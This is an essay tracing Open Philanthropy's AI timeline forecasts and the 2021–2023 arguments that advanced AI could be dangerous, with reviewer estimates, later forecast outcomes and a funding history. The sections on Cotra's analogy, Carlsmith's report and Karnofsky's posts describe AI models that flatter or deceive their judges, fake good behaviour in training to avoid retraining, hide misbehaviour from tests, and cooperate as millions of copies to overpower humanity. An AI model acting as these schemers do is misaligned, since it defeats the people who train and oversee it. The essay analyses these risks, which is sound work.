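The method is most useful as a reply to people who think decades of disappointment make AGI very unlikely. Sixty-four years of failure are weak evidence if the task looked likely from the start to take a century or more. In Davidson's framework, anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% must have expected from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. But the chance assigned to the first year is a guess, and it affects the answer more than anything else.

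### What Karnofsky told his readers

In the 2021 series, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He called biological anchors the most informative forecast he knew, with some caveats, and wrote a summary of it for general readers. His numbers were more cautious than Cotra's, and his 50% date was eight years later than hers.

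He expected readers to demand exceptionally strong evidence for such a claim. In the part of the series about the burden of proof, he argued that they should not set the bar too high, because this century already looks unusual even before considering AI in detail. His reasons included the speed of today's economic growth and the fact that it cannot last.

Davidson's work gives this argument some numerical support, since even someone who knows nothing about AI's methods can arrive at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, close to Karnofsky's 10% for transformative AI. Karnofsky's estimate for 2100 depends much more on other evidence. To move from Davidson's 20% to Karnofsky's two thirds, that evidence has to multiply the odds by eight, although part of the gap exists because transformative AI is easier to achieve than AGI. A lower burden of proof makes the claim worth considering, but readers who accept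 two thirds are mostly relying on biological anchors.

Karnofsky also had to answer people who asked what the experts thought. In Cold Takes' short summary of the series, he wrote that there was no "field of AI forecasting" and no consensus like the one on climate change. Surveys of AI researchers gave roughly similar dates, but building AI systems is a different skill from predicting them. He admitted that no expert consensus supported the series' claims, but argued that people should take them seriously anyway, since none contradicted them.

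This is fair, and he had drawn the same lesson from the experts' silence before 2015. But it leaves readers dependent on a few people who knew each other. Carlsmith's and Cotra's reports both grew out of discussions with Dario Amodei, whose opinions had also shaped the 2016 estimate. Open Philanthropy had made the reasoning much easier to check but found few independent sources for it.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

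Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Cotra in a long essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. His main point, as the Less Wrong post *The Bio Anchors Forecast* summarises it, is that evolution and human researchers search for intelligence in completely different ways, so the amount of computation one search needs is a poor guide to how much the other needs. Researchers can have insights, which evolution cannot, so they should be able to find much more efficient designs.

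Yudkowsky also thought people had been making such estimates for decades without success. In Scott Alexander's paraphrase on Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky predicted that two years before the end of the world, someone would publish another estimate putting AGI 30 years away. He offered no better method, and believed nobody could predict when such a discovery would come until just before it happened, if then.

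In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky wrote that Yudkowsky was mainly attacking assumptions the report explicitly did not make about how people would develop transformative AI. He called the report's method the biggest "non-trust-based" influence on his own timelines, meaning the biggest that did not depend on trusting someone's judgement.

His Cold Takes supplement *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* explained how he used biological anchors. He agreed with most of the weaknesses that critics had found. But he argued that transformative AI will probably arrive by the end of the century if people can afford by then to train brain-sized models on extremely hard tasks, and perhaps even to match the computation of all evolution. An insight of the kind Yudkowsky expected would only make it arrive sooner.

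The anchors give a rough latest date for transformative AI, as long as data and money keep up with computation. They don't show that it won't arrive early, because they can't rule out a route that needs less computation, and Yudkowsky's objection holds on this point. Yet Cotra gave only a 10% chance by 2031, and readers could easily take her median of 2052 as advice about how long they had.

### The AI Worldviews Contest

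In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its mind about AI. Entrants in the AI Worldviews Contest could address the chance of AGI by 2043, or the chance that humans would lose control of AGI and suffer an existential catastrophe if it arrived by 2070.

One of the two first prizes went to an argument based on interest rates. People who expect to be far richer in 30 years, or to be dead by then, have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher interest. Real interest rates were low, so investors apparently expected neither. Most of the other winners argued that AI was less dangerous than many of Open Philanthropy's advisers believed.

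Open Philanthropy deserves credit for paying people to disagree with it. But the argument from interest rates shows what investors believed, and they may not have thought about the question, as Karnofsky concluded about AI researchers in 2015. Cotra had relied on a similar argument when she assumed that companies would already have built a transformative model if one were cheap to build.

### Where biological anchors went wrong

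By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median earlier, to about 2040. In 2023 Davidson published a new version of the model in which AI helps to improve AI, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Both dates soon looked too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 reassessment of the report on Astral Codex Ten, traces most of the error to a single input.

Cotra had expected "effective" computation, the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. It grew by a factor of 10.7. She was nearly right about spending and the price of computing, but she had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and they became about 200% more efficient.

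Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition programs. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match a 2012 program's performance fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. She chose a slower rate for a transformative model because researchers could not measure their progress toward one directly, as they could with image recognition. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like image recognition. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her forecasting model.

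Faster growth makes the forecast date much earlier. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train, and the medium-horizon anchor required about 3 × 10^11 times as many. Growth of 3.6 times a year would close that gap in about 21 years, while growth of 10.7 times a year would close it in about 11, by 2031. The analyst John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model and got 2030. Cotra's original forecast had given less than a 10% chance of transformative AI by then.

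Alexander thought the report had got the hardest part right, because AI had improved fairly predictably and mainly through more computation. Yudkowsky had thought a new approach might replace deep learning, and none had. But he had also argued that AGI would arrive before the 2050s by some route, and that now looks correct.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety group Apollo Research, had identified the weakness earlier. He pointed out that the model used single values for the rates of progress, which made its forecast overconfident. If Cotra had used a wide range for the rate of algorithmic progress, the probability of early dates would have been higher.

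### Forecasts and results in 2025 and 2026

Cotra also publicly reviewed her predictions for 2025 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated AI's progress on almost every benchmark, but badly underestimated how much money it would make. She expected the leading AI companies' annualised revenue to reach about $17 billion by December, and it reached about $30.5 billion.

For 2026 she did expect too little. She made one set of predictions that she thought about 80% likely to come true by the end of the year, and a harder set that she thought about 20% likely. By early March, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she already considered her forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative". She scored the other tasks in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026):

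| Task | Chance she gave in January | Result by August |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Yes; several systems got perfect scores |
| Write a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal | 20% | Good enough mathematics, but doubtful writing |
| Organise a child's birthday party | 80% | Unclear |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Nowhere near |

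Overall, AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted in January. Mathematics was furthest ahead. Over a couple of months, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software had verified them.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%. Forecasters in this small field read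 each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Both milestones are narrower than transformative AI.

By December 2026, AI had solved open problems in mathematics, but it had not met any of Open Philanthropy's definitions of transformative AI. People still directed scientific research and did most paid work, and the world economy was not growing by 20–30% a year.

### Judging the 2016 and 2021 figures

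Karnofsky's 2016 claim of an "at least 10%" chance of transformative AI by 2036 will be hard to fault whatever happens, because it set only a minimum. That minimum was sensible, and far more useful than the common assumption that transformative AI could not arrive for generations. As a central estimate, 10% would now look much too low, because 2036 is still a decade away and some careful forecasters think AI has a sizeable chance of automating its own research within about two years.

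The 2021 figures are more informative than the earlier ones but have held up worse. Karnofsky still gave only a "more than 10%" chance of transformative AI by 2036, although GPT-3 had appeared since his earlier forecast. Spread evenly, the earlier 10% over 20 years is about 0.5% a year, and the new 10% over 15 years is about 0.7%, so he had become only slightly more confident about the near future. He gave a 50% chance by 2060, a date that now looks decades too late. If transformative AI arrives around 2030, he will have given that outcome at most a little over a 10% chance. His claim that it would probably arrive this century looks stronger than it did in 2021.

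In 2016 Karnofsky correctly judged that a few general methods might be enough for transformative AI, but readers had to trust friends of his whose list of open problems they could not see. The 2021 forecast was less accurate about timing, but its reasoning was much better documented. Cotra had published her assumptions, so other people could find the faulty one, replace it and get a date near 2030. The Worldview Investigations team existed to make this kind of checking possible. The team's mistake was to spend so little effort on an input that could change the forecast date by more than a decade.

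Yudkowsky's charge that such estimates encouraged delay is more convincing about the 2021 figures than about the 2016 one, which had led Open Philanthropy to act at once. A reader who took 2060 as the likely date could reasonably start a long course of study or save money for later, and Karnofsky's advice was mostly to prepare. Someone who began a five-year doctorate in 2021 would have finished in 2026, perhaps only a few years before transformative AI arrived.

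For most readers, though, 2060 was much earlier than anything they had imagined, so the series probably made them hurry. It is more likely to have delayed people who already took AI risk seriously and might otherwise have planned for the 2030s. They include the staff who decided how much of Open Philanthropy's money to save for later, but nobody has measured any such delay.

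## 2021 to 2023: explaining why advanced AI could be dangerous

The "most important century" posts argued that AI could transform the world within decades, but most of them, like Open Philanthropy's earlier writing, said little about how this could go wrong. The 2015 cause report gave only an impression that machines were acquiring knowledge faster than suitable values, and in 2016 Karnofsky thought a catastrophic accident was not very likely. Between 2021 and 2023, he and two colleagues explained in much more detail why an AI system might turn against the people who built it.

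Joe Carlsmith wrote a long report that gave a probability for each step of the argument. Ajeya Cotra wrote a nontechnical guest post for Cold Takes. Karnofsky then wrote a second series of posts, partly because he had noticed that people who accepted AI could be dangerous usually pictured humans misusing it.

### The child who inherits a company

Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, asked her readers to imagine that they were eight years old and had inherited a company worth $1 trillion. The child has no trusted adult to turn to and must hire someone to run the company, invest the money and act as a parent. There are no CVs or references, so the child can judge applicants only by an interview or a trial. Three kinds of people apply:

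- **Saints** want to look after the child's long-term interests.
- **Sycophants** do whatever pleases the child now or satisfies the letter of the instructions.
- **Schemers** have plans of their own and want the money and power.

The child could ask the applicants to explain their plans, but couldn't tell a good plan from one that only sounds good. Choosing the adult whose decisions are most like an eight-year-old's would ruin the company. The child could also let each applicant run the company for a trial period and see who gets the best results, but a schemer would behave well until the trial was over.

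The child stands for a developer, and the hiring process stands for training. The developer sees what the model does but knows little about why. Cotra illustrated this with a set of red objects of the same shape, which she called "thneebs". Asked to choose between a new object with only the right shape and one with only the right colour, most people say the first is the thneeb, but neural networks usually pick the second. Both rules fit every original example, so neither choice is a mistake.

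A sycophant model could emerge because human approval is an imperfect score. For example, a financial adviser model that earns approval for high returns might put its customers' money into Ponzi schemes, which report excellent returns until they collapse. If people discovered this and punished the model, it might become honest or hide its deception better, and they would struggle to tell which.

Cotra's example of a schemer is a model trained to design drugs. Early in training, a better grasp of chemistry and physics nearly always leads to better drugs, so the model might develop the goal of understanding chemistry and physics. Later it learns enough to realise that it is an AI in training and that its trainers want something else. They would retrain it if it openly pursued its own goal, so it designs the best drugs it can until they can no longer control it. Better scoring could correct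 a sycophant, because the fault lies in what people reward, but it might not correct a schemer, which would try to do well under any scoring system.

One weakness of the analogy is that job applicants arrive with their characters already formed, whereas training forms a model's character. One reader pointed out that developers in effect raise the adults they hire, so they might spot a future schemer early and change its upbringing. Another worried about a saint who slightly misunderstands what the child needs, a case the three categories leave out. The analogy also doesn't show how common each kind of applicant is, and the risk would be small if training nearly always produced saints.

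Cotra acknowledged optimists' objection that the comparison made models seem too human. They thought advanced models might act from habit, or have goals limited to the task at hand, and never form long-term plans. They also hoped to reward models for reporting each other's misbehaviour. Pessimists replied that schemers would not care about the reward and would do better by cooperating with each other. They expected perhaps a couple of years between the first true schemers and models powerful enough to decide humanity's future, which would leave little time to practise dealing with schemers. Cotra called her own view unstable but gave significant weight to the pessimists' arguments. Carlsmith's later report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examined whether models would fake good behaviour during training to gain power.

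### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examined how a capable AI system with the wrong objectives might try to stop people from cleaning up the damage it causes, because they could prevent it from achieving those objectives. Aircraft crashes and nuclear meltdowns also do terrible damage, but they do not involve a system that actively resists the cleanup.

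He compared AI with the rise of humans more cautiously than the 2015 cause report did. He noted that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people will have a great deal of control over how they build AI.

His argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people. He estimated how likely each premise was by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true:

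| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
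| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe, in this sense, destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

He put the second premise at 80%, which leaves room for an economy that runs on many specialised programs, none of which plans on its own. He found the third premise hard to judge. Developers need a system that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, not in every imaginable one, and he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might achieve a lot. Tests should also reveal many problems, unless a system is deceiving its makers.

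He expected smaller accidents to give warning before any accident cost $1 trillion, about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina. After a disaster on that scale, governments might ban some systems. He pointed out that nuclear accidents had led countries to build fewer reactors, and that people had largely refrained from human cloning. But he was pessimistic about international cooperation, and expected reckless developers to put pressure on careful ones.

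In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Expecting advanced AI sooner would not by itself explain the change, because his other figures would give only about 8% even if the first premise were certain.

### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked reviewers for their own probabilities. The staff explained in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that even rough numbers were better than words like "plausible". Twelve reviewers gave overall estimates, with a median of about 3%, but the highest was nearly four million times the lowest. Some of them show where the disagreement lay:

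| Reviewer | Safe systems much harder to build | Humanity permanently loses power | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 75% | 95% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Carlsmith | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 40% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

Garfinkel thought developers might easily select systems that did not seek power, and doubted the comparison with human evolution. Aschenbrenner expected people to correct problems fairly easily with better cybersecurity, control over computing power and help from other AI systems. He also saw only a 50% chance that humans losing power to AI would be a catastrophe, because the AI might have values only slightly different from ours.

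Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, gave the highest estimate, more than 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he praised the report as clear and well reasoned, but he expected governments and companies to respond so incompetently that they could fail even if alignment was not especially hard.

Some reviewers' forecasts of AI progress now look too low. The philosopher David Wallace gave a 10% chance that by 2070 anyone could build systems meeting Carlsmith's definition, and Aschenbrenner gave 25%. By 2026, AI agents were planning and carrying out long tasks and had solved open problems in mathematics, so they already met much of that definition. This progress is little evidence for or against the later premises, on which the reviewers disagreed far more.

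### Does multiplying the premises bias the answer?

A long chain of premises can make almost anything look unlikely. Someone who avoids probabilities above 90%, even for things that are practically certain, and so assigns 90% to each of six premises will get 53% when they multiply them. People may also fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If AI had just done $1 trillion of damage, people would have learned a lot about how badly it was being handled, and should be more worried about the next step.

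Kokotajlo's answers illustrate the problem, because his six probabilities multiply to about 44% but he gave 65% overall. Soares thought the argument should be reversed, because many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

Carlsmith replied to these objections that an argument with few premises can hide how many separate things have to happen, which biases the answer upwards. To test his result, he divided the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 4.6%, close to his original answer. He admitted that this was a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also agreed that a catastrophe could happen without all six being true, and would have added a percentage point or two for this.

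His overall probability deserves little weight. It ranged from 1% to 40% when he used low and high figures for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also noted that he mostly discussed the subject with friends and colleagues who were already worried about it. The separate premises are more useful because readers can see which one they reject. Researchers also used them to organise the evidence, as in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023).

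### Would an AI system actually seek power?

Thorstad, the philosopher who gave the lowest estimate, wanted a better argument for instrumental convergence, here the claim that systems would seek power whatever their goals. He distinguished this from the weaker claim that power would help almost any agent get what it wants, which he considered nearly trivial because it is also true of toddlers and toads. He argued that the weaker claim doesn't imply that an agent will try to take power from humanity.

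In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe needs the stronger claim and that none of the leading defences of that claim establishes it. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) rejected some researchers' attempts to support the claim with mathematical theorems about ideal agents.

Karnofsky had tried to answer this kind of objection in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a 2022 Cold Takes post. Many people want to be rich, he wrote, and controlling the world would help, but nobody he knew was trying to get rich that way. People have no realistic chance of succeeding, and some would think it wrong to try. A sufficiently advanced AI system might have a realistic chance, and he thought it would be hard to train one to refuse on principle, because developers can punish only the attempts they notice.

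Karnofsky conceded that some aims give no reason to seek control, such as winning a chess championship fairly or sitting in a chair for five minutes. But he suggested that training might eliminate systems with modest aims. For example, a system might behave well only because it wants to stay in use until it can double its computing power. Once it had done so, it would stop being useful, and its developers would replace it. After many rounds, the remaining systems might be those with aims too ambitious to satisfy so easily. Karnofsky found this part of his argument less convincing than the rest, and the theorems had not persuaded him either.

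Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that a capable system would try to take over. But his objection does not justify a probability as low as 0.1% for the third premise. The systems that companies actually build might still try to take over, and the way to find out is to study how training affects them.

### How training could reward deception

Karnofsky used "aim" in a limited sense that didn't require feelings or desires. The chess computer Deep Blue aimed for checkmate in that it compared possible moves and chose those most likely to lead there. An assistant with a web browser might similarly aim to buy a great television at a great price. Its possible moves would include lying to a seller, and it might lie without any malice.

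He then described how well-meaning developers could accidentally train a system to deceive them. People ask it questions and reward the answers they think are correct. If these judges are wrong about five questions in every hundred (an invented figure), a system that always tells the truth earns 95 rewards, while one that works out and repeats what the judges believe earns all 100. Training therefore favours the second system.

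The developers could ask a panel to examine some answers more carefully, but the system would then do best by giving answers that convinced the panel. Karnofsky cited an early example of this problem from an experiment in which people judged through a camera whether a robot had grasped an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it.

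He concluded that disaster was more than 50% likely if developers built extremely powerful systems with methods like those of 2022 and took no specific measures against the danger. He had sounded far less pessimistic in 2016, when he was counting on people to take such measures. He assumed there would be none to simplify the problem, and readers who miss that assumption could easily mistake the figure for a forecast.

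### Hundreds of millions of copies

Earlier accounts, including Bostrom's, mostly imagined a machine far more intelligent than any person. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, also from 2022, Karnofsky argued that human-level AI could overpower humanity too, because there could be so many copies of it. He reasoned that training a system takes so much more computation than running it that whoever trains the first human-level system will have enough computers to run an enormous number of copies.

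He estimated the number from Cotra's biological anchors report. As an illustration, suppose training takes 10^30 operations and each copy needs 10^14 operations a second. A year is about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so the same amount of computation could run

10^30 ÷ (10^14 × 3.2 × 10^7) ≈ 3 × 10^8

copies for a year, or about 300 million. If each copy needed ten times as much computation, there would still be 30 million. Karnofsky's own figure was several hundred million, more than 1,000 times the number of people who worked for Intel or Google. The copies could then earn money to pay for more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the ones they had.

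People could try to switch off the computers, but he thought a population that large would probably find a way to protect itself, for instance by recruiting human allies. He did not expect rival companies' systems to keep each other in check if the systems had more in common with each other than with people.

The post makes it easier to believe that AI could win such a conflict, because readers don't have to imagine a mind beyond human understanding. But Karnofsky deliberately assumed that the copies would cooperate against humanity. If most of them worked faithfully for people, they would be a defence against the rest. The number of copies therefore makes alignment more important, but it is not evidence that alignment will fail.

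### Why passing a test might prove little

Car makers crash test cars, see what breaks and change the design. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Karnofsky wished that AI safety research could work like this and gave four reasons why it might not:

- **The Lance Armstrong problem.** Armstrong seemed unusually clean for a champion cyclist because he hid his doping well. An AI system that stops misbehaving in tests may have become honest or may have become better at hiding.
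- **The King Lear problem.** Lear's daughters flattered him until he gave them his kingdom. A system may behave well while people are in control of it, and nobody can safely test what it would do if they were not.
- **The lab mice problem.** The systems of 2022 were mostly too limited to deceive their supervisors, so studying them was like studying human medicine using only mice.
- **The first contact problem.** Methods that work on systems with roughly human abilities may fail on far more capable ones.

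He hoped researchers would learn to examine a system's internal workings, which might reveal deception that its behaviour did not. They could also train one system to supervise another, or create small, deceptive systems to study while the stakes were low.

MIRI's *Truth and Advantage*, published in March 2023 in response to a draft of the post, argued that Karnofsky had missed a problem. In its example, developers want to keep an AI system from discovering that the Earth is round. As the system becomes more capable, it may invent trigonometry or telescopes and work out the truth from small clues. The King Lear problem doesn't describe this case, because the system was never hiding anything. A system might similarly discover, without having planned to, that it could achieve more by getting around its supervisors. The developers could prevent such discoveries only by making the system much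 less capable. The response led to further discussion with Karnofsky.

These are good reasons to distrust a clean test result, but they also make the theory hard to disprove, because a safe system and a skilled deceiver would both pass the same tests. Good behaviour alone can never reassure someone who treats every good result as possible deception, so evidence about what happens inside a system is especially important.

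### Racing, and choosing what to tell people

Competition makes these dangers worse. In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022) described the dilemma of a careful developer, who may cause a catastrophe by moving too fast but may let someone less careful reach advanced AI first by moving too slowly. He hoped that careful developers would stay far enough ahead to contain the damage from others, perhaps with the help of their own AI systems.

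Karnofsky thought that explaining AI risk badly could speed up the race to build advanced AI. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Karnofsky (2023) imagined someone trying to convince a friend that AI will be powerful and that building it carelessly is dangerous. The friend understands the first point more easily and decides to help the right country or company build it first. Karnofsky said he had seen this happen several times, though he gave no examples, and he particularly worried about people in national security.

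Karnofsky therefore advised against telling people only that AI would soon be very important, or only that it was dangerous in some general way. He wanted people to understand that misaligned AI would threaten everyone, including its makers, and that a system might deceive its testers. He also wanted companies to have to show that a system was safe before releasing it, and more people to value alignment research. By this standard, his 2021 series had been risky, since it did far more to show that AI would be important than to explain misalignment.

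In 2025 he still seemed to believe that developers were taking too much risk, but in a July interview with Wiblin he disputed the common explanation that every company wished it could slow down and felt forced to race. If he is right, an agreement to slow down would also have to win over companies that do not want one. By then he worked for Anthropic, whose president is his wife, so he had a personal stake in the question.

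Cotra had also turned from forecasting AI's arrival to studying misalignment, as 80,000 Hours noted when it interviewed her. In 2023 she and the journalist Kelsey Piper started the blog Planned Obsolescence, where they wrote short posts on these questions for a wider audience.

### Bing Chat

In February 2023 Microsoft released a test version of a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot threatened some users, called others liars and told one man that it loved him. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Karnofsky (2023) answered "yes and no" to the question of whether this behavior was an early sign of the danger he had described.

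Karnofsky doubted that Bing Chat had goals of its own. He guessed that it was acting out the kind of story it had seen in its training data, and that Microsoft had left out some of the training that made ChatGPT polite. He was disturbed that no outsider could clearly explain its behaviour, and that companies were racing to build larger systems they understood no better. He expected Bing Chat to become less strange, and warned that this might falsely reassure people.

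He interpreted the incident with restraint, though he could have used it to frighten people. The chatbot's threats were poor evidence of scheming, since a system hiding its intentions would be unlikely to threaten its users. The incident did show that a large company would release a product without knowing how it would behave.

### Judging the argument by how models behave

An incident with an AI system can support one part of this argument without supporting the rest. Suppose testers tell a model that it is in a simulation but accidentally connect it to the internet, and it breaks into a real company's computers to finish its task.

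This would support Karnofsky's claim that a system can do serious harm without malice, just because the harmful action helps it complete a task, like the assistant in his example that lies to get a cheap television. But it would be the reverse of the King Lear problem, in which the daughters behave well until the test is over. This model would behave badly because it thought it was still being tested.

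It also would not support the story about schemers if the model hid nothing and was only pursuing the task people had given it. Evidence for a schemer would have to show that a model had an aim of its own and was behaving well to protect that aim.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives a positive assessment of how well aligned current models are but expresses serious concern about future ones. If developers can easily detect all the faults that matter, they can train them away, and the problem may prove fairly easy. It will be harder if later systems have faults that people can't see in their behaviour. Current models would probably behave well in either case, so their good behaviour should reduce the worry somewhat, but much less for systems far more capable than their supervisors. In 2025, Karnofsky still put the chance that things would go well at roughly 50%, even if people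 went on being reckless.

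## 2016 to 2026: what the funder told other donors

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had more money than it was ready to spend, and it asked other donors for almost nothing. By 2025 it was telling anyone who could give $250,000 a year that AI safety needed their donations. Between those years, it explained fewer of its grants and made a large grant to an AI company, which people still argue about. Several people who had shaped its views on AI went on to found or join a different AI company.

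### Fewer explanations

Open Philanthropy published a detailed account of most of its grants until September 2016, when it stopped doing so by default. Karnofsky thought that GiveWell had to explain itself almost completely because it was asking the public to follow its recommendations, but that Open Philanthropy only had to share enough for others to learn from. Its staff would still describe many grants at length and list nearly all grants in a public database. They would also use the word "transparency" less, because it seemed to imply that they would share everything.

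One new reason to publish less was policy work, where publishing a group's plans can help its opponents prepare. Karnofsky had also once thought it a shame that foundations, which answer to nobody, so rarely speak openly. But in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, he wrote that he had come to see "both less benefit and more cost" in doing so, and that he was most surprised by how small the benefit was.

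Open Philanthropy still intended to share more with people it trusted. A rich donor could therefore learn things about its AI grants that an ordinary reader could not, and its public writing became less useful for understanding why it made any particular grant.

### What donors heard in 2017

In May 2017 Karnofsky told GiveWell's donors in New York that to understand Open Philanthropy they might have to forget much of what they knew about GiveWell. According to GiveWell's transcript (2017), he described GiveWell's typical donor as someone who wants to give $100 or $1 million now and needs a case they can check. Open Philanthropy, he said, was for people with billions of dollars, a lifetime to give the money away and their own staff. They could back projects that made sense to them and to people they trusted, even if nobody could write a convincing explanation for the internet.

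Karnofsky illustrated this with a rule for the specialists who ran each programme. He and Tuna had to be convinced by half of a specialist's grants. For another 40%, they only had to see how they might agree if they knew more. The specialist did not have to argue for the last 10%, as long as those grants carried no major risk. As a result, he said, no single person could explain every grant.

He put aside the question of when AI might become very powerful. If it ever did, he wanted there to be 100 excellent people who had already spent ten years thinking about safety. When someone asked whether Open Philanthropy could reliably forecast catastrophic risks, he said no, and added that people have a poor record of looking 20 years ahead. He had himself defended a 20-year forecast a year earlier. He said he looked for work that would be worth doing even without precise probabilities.

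Dewey gave effective altruists more detail that year. He now gave the forecast a fixed date, a greater than 10% chance by 2036, so that Open Philanthropy would not keep saying "20 years" every year. He said that few other funders had entered the field and that AI researchers had been easier to interest than expected. But he admitted that Open Philanthropy did not know how to build a field of experts on how governments and companies should respond to advanced AI.

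Open Philanthropy began its plan for technical research by funding well-known professors, including Stuart Russell in Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, because junior researchers avoid a subject that no senior person works on. It planned to fund fellowships for doctoral students next. Dewey wanted to track the growth of the field, because nobody can run repeated experiments on the future of civilisation. The field's growth would show whether the money was attracting researchers, but not whether their work was making AI safer.

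### Advice for people with less money

Open Philanthropy's staff also published suggestions for individual donors every year from 2015 to 2019 (Gertler 2019, *Open Philanthropy Staff*). They called their suggestions "reasonably strong options" and did not claim they were the best available. Making these suggestions was difficult because, as Open Philanthropy acknowledged in 2016, its staff often recommended a single grant to cover the full amount a good project needed.

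Individuals could not give to Open Philanthropy itself. In *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, a conversation with William MacAskill, Karnofsky said he hoped it would one day find far more good projects than Tuna and Moskovitz could afford, and would then ask other rich people to help. He wanted a better track record first. He advised small donors who cared about people alive today to buy mosquito nets, and found it hardest to advise those who cared most about the distant future.

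His one suggestion was that they give to groups working on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy was reluctant to provide more than half of any organisation's budget, so many of these groups needed other donors before it would give them more.

He also described how Open Philanthropy decided whether a grant of this kind was good enough. Its staff had looked for something that could absorb almost unlimited money and still reduce the risk of extinction, and chose technology for developing vaccines and treatments quickly in a pandemic. They guessed that this would cost $245 trillion for each extinction it prevented. Shared among the roughly 7 billion people then alive, that is

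$245 trillion ÷ 7 billion = $35,000

for each life saved, without counting future generations. Karnofsky thought this was in the same range as GiveWell's top charities, but called the analysis "very questionable". A grant for AI safety had to look better than this to be worth making.

### Thirty million dollars for OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's best-known AI grant gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit. 2017 is a better date for the grant than 2016, which Karnofsky later gave from memory. The two organizations were in touch in 2016, but Naik's *Open Philanthropy Project* lists a post about the grant dated 31 March 2017. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worked on AI risk for much longer, received a grant of only $3.75 million over three years in October 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017).

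Karnofsky told GiveWell's donors that perhaps half or more of the most exciting AI research was happening in companies. Open Philanthropy could pay for safety work at OpenAI but not at Google's laboratories. It also took a seat on OpenAI's board, and Karnofsky hoped to make safety research there as interesting and prestigious as the rest of the research. Dewey called the arrangement an active partnership. He did not see it as an endorsement of publishing all AI research, because he expected OpenAI to hold back anything that would be disastrous to release.

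Open Philanthropy's page about the grant disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Critics later argued that the grant had helped to speed up AI. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a forum discussion, one defender who had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky was practically certain that OpenAI would have started without the money. The defender thought OpenAI would probably have had to look for investors sooner, or that its first backers might have given more. A critic replied that research of this kind is a gamble, like paying $1 million for each ball drawn from an urn, when each ball has a 1% chance of being a winner.

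On those figures, $30 million buys 30 draws and a 26% chance of at least one winner. But if OpenAI could already spend $300 million, it had a 95% chance without the grant, and the grant would add only about one percentage point. The critic accepted that the effect would be small if OpenAI had plenty of other money. OpenAI's original funders had spoken of up to $1 billion, but it is unclear how much of that would have been available when OpenAI needed it.

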